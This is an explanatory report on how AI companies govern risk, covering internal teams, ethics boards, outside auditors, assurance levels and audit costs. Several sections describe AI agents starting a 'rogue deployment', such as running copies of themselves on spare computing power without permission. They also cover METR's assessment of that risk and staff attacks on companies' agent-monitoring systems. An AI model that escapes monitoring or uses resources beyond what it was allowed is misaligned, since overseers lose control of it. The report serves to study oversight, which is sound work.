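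The evidence for internal audit on its own is somewhat better. A survey of chief auditors at 37 multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited units of the same company, and found that managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. However, managers may feel safer after an audit even if the risk hasn't fallen. Other studies link internal audit with stronger controls and better detection of fraud. Fraud leaves records that an auditor can check against a known rule, but an auditor of AI safety may have to judge whether a new kind of test measures anything useful.

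The critics' account of how the model fails is plausible. The people who take risks earn more by making a profit than by preventing harm. Risk staff can come to share the outlook of these people because they work so closely with them, or can lack the technical knowledge to challenge them. Auditors may side with senior managers. Having three groups can also make each less careful, since "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", as two scholars of the model put it. In an AI company, the product and security teams might each assume that the other checks contractors' access to a new AI model.

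Schuett accepts much of this but still recommends the model, because assigning every risk to a named person should reveal some of these gaps. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on plausibility, as Schuett acknowledges. The groups also have to share what they know, which few companies do well. The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026) reports a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which 60% said their organisation had not started to integrate this work or was at an early stage, and only 9% called the effort mature.

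When Schuett looked at AI companies in 2023, their risk and audit teams were less developed than those of most companies. The big technology companies had such teams, but these mainly dealt with lawsuits, reputation and other dangers to the company. Medium-sized AI laboratories usually had no internal audit team.

### What leaders have to keep

Most of an assessment consists of factual questions, such as how often a filter fails, and whoever knows most about the subject should answer them. Drafting the report and looking for flaws in it are also jobs for specialists. But accepting the remaining risk means weighing harm to some people against benefits to others, and a security engineer has no special authority to do that.

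Whoever accepts a risk should also be able to reduce it, by delaying the launch, paying for better safeguards or cancelling the product. If a firm asks its ethics lead to sign off a release but lets the head of sales set the date, the signature mainly gives the firm someone to blame. The IIA's 2020 version of the three lines model makes the governing body "ultimately accountable for governance", however much work it delegates.

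A board can let a product manager accept risks below a limit it has set, just as it lets managers spend up to a certain amount. It is still answerable for the limit, for the choice of manager, and for checking that the small risks don't add up to a large one. A business that buys a model can't leave the decision about its risks to the developer either. A recruitment agency can ask the developer how the model performed in tests, but the agency itself chose to rank applicants with it.

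A company can delegate the power to refuse a release more easily than the power to approve one. It can let several people stop a launch, because a mistaken refusal usually loses the company time and money, whereas approving a harmful product may hurt people who had no say in the decision. Refusals can still keep useful products from people who need them, so a sensible rule is that a block holds until someone more senior lifts it in writing and gives reasons.

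### One release decision, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a company has set a limit of one successful attack on a hospital every 100 years. Three weeks before launch, a tester finds a new way around the filters that works in 8 of 20 attempts. With a 40% failure rate and the earlier figures for the number of attackers and their chances of success, the company would expect one successful attack about every 60 years, which is more often than its limit allows.

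The tester reports this to the head of product, who is responsible for the risk and can stop the launch immediately. If the head of product does nothing, the tester needs another way to report it. One option is internal audit, which Schuett suggests could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

Next the chief risk officer's team repeats the test on its own computers and gets a similar result. The risk officer should also be able to block the launch, even if the head of product objects. Measure 8.1 doesn't mention that power, so the company has to write it into its own rules.

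The product team then adds a second filter. In a new round of tests, 3 of 40 attempts succeed, which lowers the estimate to about one attack every 330 years. With so few attempts, the true failure rate could still be about 20%, but even that would mean about one attack every 120 years, just inside the limit. The risk officer records this result and the narrow margin.

Internal audit now checks whether the team tested the version it will release, and whether anyone left failed attempts out of the count. The auditor doesn't approve or block anything. If the head of product had quietly swapped in a faster model after the tests, the auditor would report it to the board's risk committee without asking the chief executive first.

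The chief executive can still cancel the launch but can't single-handedly overrule the risk officer. If they disagree, the risk committee decides whether to refuse the release or accept the remaining risk on the company's behalf. If it accepts the risk, it should record who voted for the release, what evidence they relied on and what would make them reconsider, such as a published method for defeating the second filter.

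This procedure takes a few days in a simple case. It fails if the tester learns about the launch only the night before, or if everyone knows the committee never refuses anything.

### What ethics staff say about their work

Interviews with people who do this work suggest that many lack the powers described in the invented example. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked mainly on responsible AI and four in machine learning more generally. Most worked, or had worked, at technology and consulting companies with thousands of employees.

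Launch deadlines were a bigger obstacle than hostility. Colleagues on product teams were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but one former employee recalled being told, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when major changes were expensive. Reviews went better when they began while a product was still an idea.

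Performance targets also caused trouble, because companies judged teams on figures such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics staff had to produce figures of their own. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to prove that the firm would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, and never saw anyone find such proof. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for comparing a model's results across groups of people, the engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. Choosing that number means deciding how much unfairness to tolerate, so the choice belongs with senior managers.

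Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships on which ethics staff relied. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

The staff had no formal authority, so they used persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". This can work well when an ethical problem is also a quality problem, as when a voice assistant doesn't understand some accents. It is less useful when the right answer is to leave AI out of a feature, and several interviewees had seen such cases.

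Ethics work could carry serious personal risks. One man started the AI ethics work at his company, then left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before or after a launch, with no protection if he spoke up. Interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised groups faced greater risks, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her.

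Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for the study, but many refused to be interviewed, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have had worse experiences than the rest, or the most frightened may have stayed silent. The interviews also predate most of the large safety teams at frontier developers. Still, the findings are consistent with a separate survey that Ali and colleagues cite, in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. One interviewee, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was "well-managed" and such problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

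### Teams that companies overruled or closed

Several public cases fit this pattern, although the companies tell them differently.

In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. The team had warned that an image generator could harm artists by imitating their styles, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. According to Platformer, Microsoft began testing the product publicly without adopting the team's suggestions. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns. It also kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years.

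In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both team leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported that the team had never received its 20%. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

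A company that closes its safety team may continue the work by moving specialists into product teams. There they can spot problems early, which is what many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted, but they may report to the manager whose launch they ought to challenge. Spreading safety staff through the company is therefore a reasonable way to support the people responsible for the risk, but a poor way to monitor them. An assessor who hears that a company has "integrated" its safety team should find out who outside the product teams can still test a model, and whether that person can take concerns to the board.

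### Ethics boards

An ethics board is a group, often of outsiders, that advises on or decides difficult cases for a company or university. Schuett thinks such a board could take on some of internal audit's work if it were independent of management. Boards bring in people whose careers don't depend on the next launch, but their powers vary greatly.

Google announced an outside council on AI on 26 March 2019, with eight members and plans for four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees soon signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. On 4 April Google closed the council, saying that it could not function as the company had wanted, and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. The members had little protection, since Google could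 dismiss everyone it had appointed within ten days of announcing the council. The council never met, so the quality of its advice cannot be judged.

Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had a more serious ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. The board seems to have influenced that decision, though Axon also cited the technology's limits and might have waited anyway. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop Taser drones for schools.

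Nine members resigned. They objected to the plan, including the constant surveillance it would involve, and to Axon going ahead despite their objections. Smith had paused the project the day before the resignations became public. He said the announcement had been meant to start a discussion about an idea, not to launch a product, and he regretted that members had left before the company could address their questions. The board could not stop the announcement, but its members could put public pressure on Axon by leaving together and explaining why. It is unclear how much the resignations contributed to the pause, because the plan had drawn plenty of other criticism.

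Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has more direct power, because researchers who apply to a participating grant programme can't receive the money until they complete the review. They must describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from different fields reads the statement and may ask for changes or further discussion. The review fills a gap in ordinary research ethics review, which usually ignores how results might later affect people outside the study.

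Bernstein and colleagues (2021), who designed the process, described its first year in *Ethics and Society Review*. The panel reviewed 41 proposals to a large AI grant programme. It most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. All 26 researchers who answered a survey were willing to submit future projects for review, and 15 (58%) felt the review had influenced the design of their project.

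These are good results for a process that can hold up people's funding, but the sample was small, and the range of uncertainty around the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. There was also no comparison group. Researchers had a reason to be polite about a panel they would meet again, and their reports that a design changed do not show that it became less harmful. Even so, unlike the ethics staff in the interviews, the review could not be skipped when a deadline was close.

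A company could copy Stanford's grant programme by withholding computing power for a large training run until a panel had reviewed the plan. This would be harder for a company to sustain than for Stanford, because the company could lose customers to a rival if a project started a month late.

### Which powers make a difference?

Control over money or release seems to matter most, though three boards are too few to separate the effects of different powers. Stanford's researchers had to respond to the panel, while Axon could proceed whatever its board voted. Some companies have set up this kind of control. In September 2024 OpenAI said that its board's safety and security committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This committee is closer to the oversight role in Measure 8.1 than to a panel of outside advisers, because its members are directors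 with legal duties to the company.

A board's power to block a release is of little use without information. Members should be able to see test results, including the bad ones, and to question the staff who produced them without a manager in the room. They also need to know about projects early enough to change them easily, because a board that first hears about a product in the week of its announcement can only object to it. The company shouldn't choose which cases the board sees, because it would be tempted to send the easy ones.

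Board members also need protection from dismissal, such as fixed terms, and a budget that management can't cut midyear. Meta went further with its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Meta funds the board through a separate trust and has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts. But the board's wider policy recommendations are only advisory, and it has no say over the release of AI models.

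Formal protection has limits. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Although the dispute was not about a particular safety assessment, it suggests that a board can be forced to reverse a decision it had the legal power to make if employees and investors side with management. Directors who might have to block a popular product should therefore explain their reasons to staff well in advance.

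A board's right to publish its advice is weaker than a veto but harder for a company to ignore. It lets outsiders learn that a company rejected advice and discourages the company from keeping a board for show. A board could publish its recommendation, the company's answer and the number of cases it had considered, and leave out technical details that would help attackers. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the board is strict or compliant. When the Associated Press asked the chair of OpenAI's safety committee in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, he declined to say, citing confidentiality.

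## What can outside auditors and evaluators do that staff cannot?

A company's staff know its models better than outsiders do, but people outside the company have limited reason to trust what staff report. An employee who says that the safety filters work may own shares in the company and report to a manager who has to meet a launch date. The same finding is more believable from an outsider, provided that the company didn't choose the questions, withhold unfavorable evidence or edit the answer.

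Outsiders also find problems that staff have missed. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found a number of new vulnerabilities. Brundage and colleagues add that British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Staff could have found such flaws, but people who build a system together tend to share assumptions about how it can fail. An auditor who works with several companies can also check whether a weakness found at one exists at the others.

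### Three services under one name

"Third-party assessment" can mean testing a model, reviewing a company's own argument, or independently assessing the company. These differ greatly in depth, but a company can truthfully call any of them an outside check.

| Service | What the outsider does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Measures what one model can do or tends to do | How staff use the model, and whether anyone would act on a bad result |
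| Reviewing an argument | Looks for errors in a company's risk report or test plan | Risks that the company left out |
| Assessing the company | Chooses the questions, gathers evidence and reaches a separate conclusion | Whatever the company conceals |

Testing models is the most common form of outside evaluation. METR has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement. But Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users get. With that access, a tester can show that a model helps with a cyberattack, but if it doesn't help, the tester may not know whether it lacks the ability or a filter is blocking it. The difference matters because someone may later get around the filter.

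A review is quicker than a full assessment because the company has already collected the evidence, but the reviewer works from the risks the company chose to cover. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review of Anthropic's August report only on the internal version of that report, and called their work relatively lightweight. In 2025 METR acknowledged that its review practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

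The industry's accounts of outside work mostly concern testing and review. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists independent tests of dangerous capabilities, reviews of the company's methods, and trials in which specialists try a model on realistic tasks from their field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, treats outside assessment as a supplement to a developer's own. Outsiders can confirm a result, check whether it holds up under a different method, or provide expertise that the company lacks. These services are useful, but the company still decides what to ask, and nothing on OpenAI's list assesses OpenAI as a whole.

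### METR's assessment of four companies

The best example of an independent company-level assessment is METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, agents assigned to tidy up old code might use spare computing power to run copies of themselves on another task.

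Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR ran its own tests and combined the results with this information, published research and the findings of the monitoring exercise at Anthropic. It then wrote a private report for each company. METR also wrote the public report, but the companies decided which of their confidential facts it could disclose.

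METR sorted the evidence into means (which harmful actions agents are able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months. No single company could have produced this finding about the industry, because none can inspect its rivals.

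The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit certain reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies still had a good deal of power over what became public. Any company could quietly withdraw before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether four companies started the exercise or five. The companies could also redact or anonymise facts. METR disclosed a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without notice.

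METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It was slow to challenge redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it hid a major danger. But comparison is one of the main things an outsider can offer, and a hospital choosing between the four companies' models would have learned little about which company was the most careful.

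### Regular assessments and embedded evaluators

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to answer three questions about their internal AI. What do internal incidents show about the models' alignment, and could training be suppressing evidence of worse problems? Could internal agents do serious harm without anyone catching them? How much is automation speeding up capability growth inside the company? The proposal covers only loss of control, so an assessor could answer all three questions without learning anything about the hiring tool.

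METR designed its pilot to be repeated periodically rather than whenever a company releases a product, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. A regular timetable is better for this kind of risk because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. An evaluator inside the company can follow up a remark in a meeting or find a document nobody thought to mention, which is hard to do when working only from requested files.

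Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Gyges is right about authority, since an embedded evaluator can watch a manager ignore a warning but can't order anyone to act on it. The evaluator can still tell the public, though, so the right to publish matters more than working inside the company.

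### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much was. An auditor at a higher level sees more, stays longer and relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor can conclude | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff; usually a few weeks | Tests of this system revealed no glaring problem | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; deliberate concealment |
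| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test records; computing records; interviews across the company; at least several months | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to every model, including its weights; continuous monitoring; power to examine anything; several years | No major training run or important change has gone unnoticed | Tampering with the monitoring tools or hardware; collusion between several parties |
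| AAL-4, very high | Records that reveal tampering; unannounced inspections; physical tests of computer chips; no end date | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor examining the hacking model from the earlier examples could report that three weeks of tests found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests, check that customers are using the model the company tested, and read the records of who approved the release. These checks would probably expose a company that had published only its most favourable results, but a company that had secretly trained a second model could still go undetected.

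In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's assessment of the four companies seems to fall between the two levels. METR looked well beyond a single system, but it relied heavily on what the companies told it, and it says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

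AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when the paper appeared, mainly because some of the tools they require did not exist. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor must account for nearly all of a company's computing power, which is technically difficult. The auditor also needs a way to study secret models and data without being able to leak them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried one system that protects both sides, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

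At AAL-4, the auditor can't trust the equipment that produces the evidence, so the chips would have to produce proof of what they had run, and inspectors would take some apart to look for tampering. Several independent audit teams would check each other's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues took this standard from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

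The levels partly address the objection that audits give false comfort. A company could advertise itself as "independently audited" after a three-week audit at AAL-1, and many customers would read too much into the phrase. Stating the level helps only readers who know the scale, so the auditor should also list what nobody checked, next to the main conclusion rather than in an appendix.

### Can a company let auditors see its secrets?

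Companies have good reasons to restrict auditors' access. Deep access gives thieves another route to a model's weights, and an auditor who works for several developers could pass one company's methods to another. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

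To manage this problem before a merger, the buyer may appoint a "clean team" that studies the other firm's confidential data but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Auditors could similarly work at an AI company's offices on monitored computers, with each person seeing only part of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues add that the company shouldn't be able to watch the tests, because its staff could then train the next model to pass them.

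They also want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, much as financial auditors qualify or withhold their opinion when a client won't show them the records. Confidentiality can justify leaving details out of the public version of an audit, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping them from the auditor.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

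Researchers have tested whether it matters who hires the auditor, although not in AI. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a scheme that the state's High Court set up in 1996, each plant had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution.

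Under the scheme's existing safeguards, auditors could lose their certification for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

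The researchers randomly selected about half the plants for a new system with four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers, not the plant, chose the auditor, and did so at random.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, which was enough to do the work properly.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days later.
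- **Rewards for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but Duflo and colleagues found that the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, and the pollution readings they reported were 50% to 70% higher. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more accurately under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from the new system attracting more honest firms.

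The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical variation between readings), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues think each one depends on the others. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, even with back-checks. A plant can also bribe an auditor it didn't choose if nobody checks the readings.

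### Would the same reform work for AI?

AI evaluators face a similar conflict of interest, because the developer usually chooses them, agrees the scope of their work and decides whether to invite them back. Nobody has shown that they invent results as the Gujarat auditors did, and the greater danger is probably that they ask easier questions or leave out an awkward finding. But the Gujarat trial gives a good reason to let someone other than the developer choose and pay them. It also suggests that certification and rotation rules aren't enough if the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

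Back-checks would be harder for AI audits than for pollution audits. The smoke from a chimney contains a definite amount of pollution, and a second team can measure it ten days later with the same equipment. A few claims about AI can be checked in a similar way. If an auditor reports that a filter fails on 5% of harmful requests and a second team finds 15% with the same method and the same version of the model, one of them has probably made a mistake. But no instrument can measure how likely a model is to resist human control. Cotra says there are no settled methods for this, and worries that all the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

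*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) warns that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Paying auditors for accuracy makes no sense where nobody can measure it, so in those cases a central fund could instead require auditors to record their methods well enough for a second team to repeat and criticise the work.

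Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. The Gujarat trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counts twelve members in the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that assess AI. If only two of them could properly test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, choosing between them at random would change little, and a conflict of interest at one would leave only the other. The newsletter post *The situation we are in* includes a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to build tests fast enough or carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request.

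Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists from several organisations, and that the field should set up an accreditation system. They would have private auditors do most of the auditing, because public agencies have trouble recruiting experts and keeping up with the technology. Public authorities would set minimum standards and punish negligence.

Another difference is that Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it played a strong part in the trial from the start, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. An AI developer that has volunteered for an audit can withdraw. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The finding on honest reporting probably applies to AI audits better than the finding on lower emissions, because plants cut their pollution when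 an honest report could lead to a penalty.

### Who pays AI evaluators?

METR accepts no payment for its model evaluations or risk assessments. Companies do give it access to their models and free tokens for running them, which METR also uses for its own research and engineering. In August 2026 it said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as fees or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the result. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026), a newsletter article, describes a growing trade in which companies pay the auditors who assess them. Taxpayers fund government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

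A fee that doesn't depend on the result prevents a company from paying for a favourable one, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. METR largely removes that motive by refusing payment, but it still needs access, and this need influenced the design of the four-company pilot and some of the judgements in it. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but even a financially independent evaluator may have nothing to study if the company stops inviting it.

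Donations can also bias evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and many of whose members prioritize catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman argues that money from this movement supports many of the forum's members, and that the same donors and staff have extensive links with AI companies. The bias could run in either direction. A donor who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may prefer evaluators who find danger, while a donor who owns part of an AI company would gain from reassuring results. Neither possibility shows that a particular finding is wrong, but readers should know who funded the evaluator.

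Brundage and colleagues would not let the audited company pay for its audit at AAL-3 and above. A central pool like the one in Gujarat is the most promising alternative. Every developer could pay in according to its size, and an independent body could assign the auditors and set their fees. Developers would have to keep paying after a bad report, which is hard to guarantee if contributions are voluntary.

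### Friends, former employers and future access

Social ties can bias evaluators too. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges argues that under the same rules METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

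The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluations, AEF-1, include rules on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in these rules. According to this critique, they overlook recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could assess a company while considering a well-paid job there. If a competitor of the audited company owns part of the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose this, but the rules don't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors can also hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

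Most of these gaps are easy to close. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Banning everyone with industry ties would go too far, because many of the people who can test the most capable models learned how at the companies that build them. A sensible rule would bar evaluators from auditing a former employer for a year or two, forbid job talks during an audit, and require evaluators to publish their remaining ties.

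Bak-Coleman's objection that is hardest to answer is that evaluators may soften a report so that the company will invite them back. Disclosure can't solve this, because they have nothing to disclose except a hope of future work. The pressure will remain as long as the company decides who gets access.

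## How much work is an assessment, and can a small firm do one?

A firm with 40 employees is unlikely to attract a team of outside evaluators, and it may have nobody whose main job is managing risk. It can still assess a product it builds on another company's model, which would probably take one person a few weeks. The procedures and records that some laws also require may take more work than the assessment itself.

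### What assessments have cost

The drug company AstraZeneca spent about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person, on an AI ethics audit in late 2021. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2024) describes how an outside firm spent 14 weeks comparing AstraZeneca's practices with the ethics principles the company had published. The auditors interviewed staff and read documents about selected projects, but did not test any models.

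Preparing for the audit took far more work than the audit itself. AstraZeneca needed over six months to agree on its principles and another year to introduce them across the company. About four full-time employees coordinated this during 2020 and 2021, or about eight person-years of work. Even so, some parts of the company still didn't know about the rules when the auditors arrived. Much of the work came from the company's size and independent business units, which a firm of 40 people doesn't have. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, so the study's favourable findings warrant some caution.

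California's privacy agency estimated the cost of a narrower task. Its rules require businesses covered by the state's privacy law to assess six kinds of risky data processing before starting them, according to Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026). The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that the new duties would take a firm 120 hours and cost $6,768. It counted only the extra organising and record-keeping, because it assumed that older laws already required firms to collect most of the information. It described complete assessments as "typically months-long processes" but did not estimate their cost. The agency later dropped some of the required items and cut its estimate of the hours by 10%, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

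Renda, Arroyo and colleagues estimated in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that certifying one high-risk system under the EU's AI Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average, as Mökander and Floridi report. That was 10% to 14% of the development cost, which implies the system cost roughly €165,000 to build.

The official estimate left out the cost of a quality management system, the procedures, records and responsibilities a firm uses to control how it builds and checks its products. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that European Commission staff thought most AI companies already had one. CEPS (2021), the think tank that led the study, put the cost of an entirely new system at €193,000 to €330,000. Critics said a small business could pay up to €400,000 in total. An EU official told Tech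 Monitor that the €400,000 figure was a maximum for companies starting from scratch and came from an expert on firms with 100 employees.

Both sides could be right about different firms. A maker of medical devices probably already has a quality management system, but a young software company may not, and the system could cost it at least eight times as much as the certificate. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since simplified the documents that smaller firms must produce. The Commission expected this to save at least €225 million a year across the EU, according to Eunews (2025), but that total doesn't show how much any one firm will save.

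All these figures are for ordinary companies or single systems, so they are a poor guide to the cost of assessing a frontier developer, where the work includes testing for dangerous capabilities and examining unreleased models.

### Tools that reduce the work

Canada's questionnaire for federal departments is useful because its score determines how much scrutiny a system receives. The first version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had around 57 questions. The current one, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risks and 41 about mitigations.

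The risk answers are worth up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25% of those points is at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and above 75% at Level IV. The rules on peer review and human involvement are stricter at higher levels. If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, it can deduct 15% from its risk score.

Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, it passes the 80% mark, and the system's risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. With 61 points, it gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III. A single point can change the level of scrutiny, which gives a team a reason to add a mitigation measure just for the point.

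The rule for unknown answers is worse, because users must choose the lowest-scoring option, so not knowing about a risk makes a system look safer. This would be a serious problem for a firm that knows little about its supplier's model. The questionnaire is free to use, but a firm that borrows it should give unknown risks the highest score instead.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publish the result. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps staff prioritise claims runs to 20 pages, although the system scored only 30 points and needed no peer review. Publication can make the effort worthwhile. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published an account of an immigration lawyer who uses the assessments to understand how software affects decisions about his clients.

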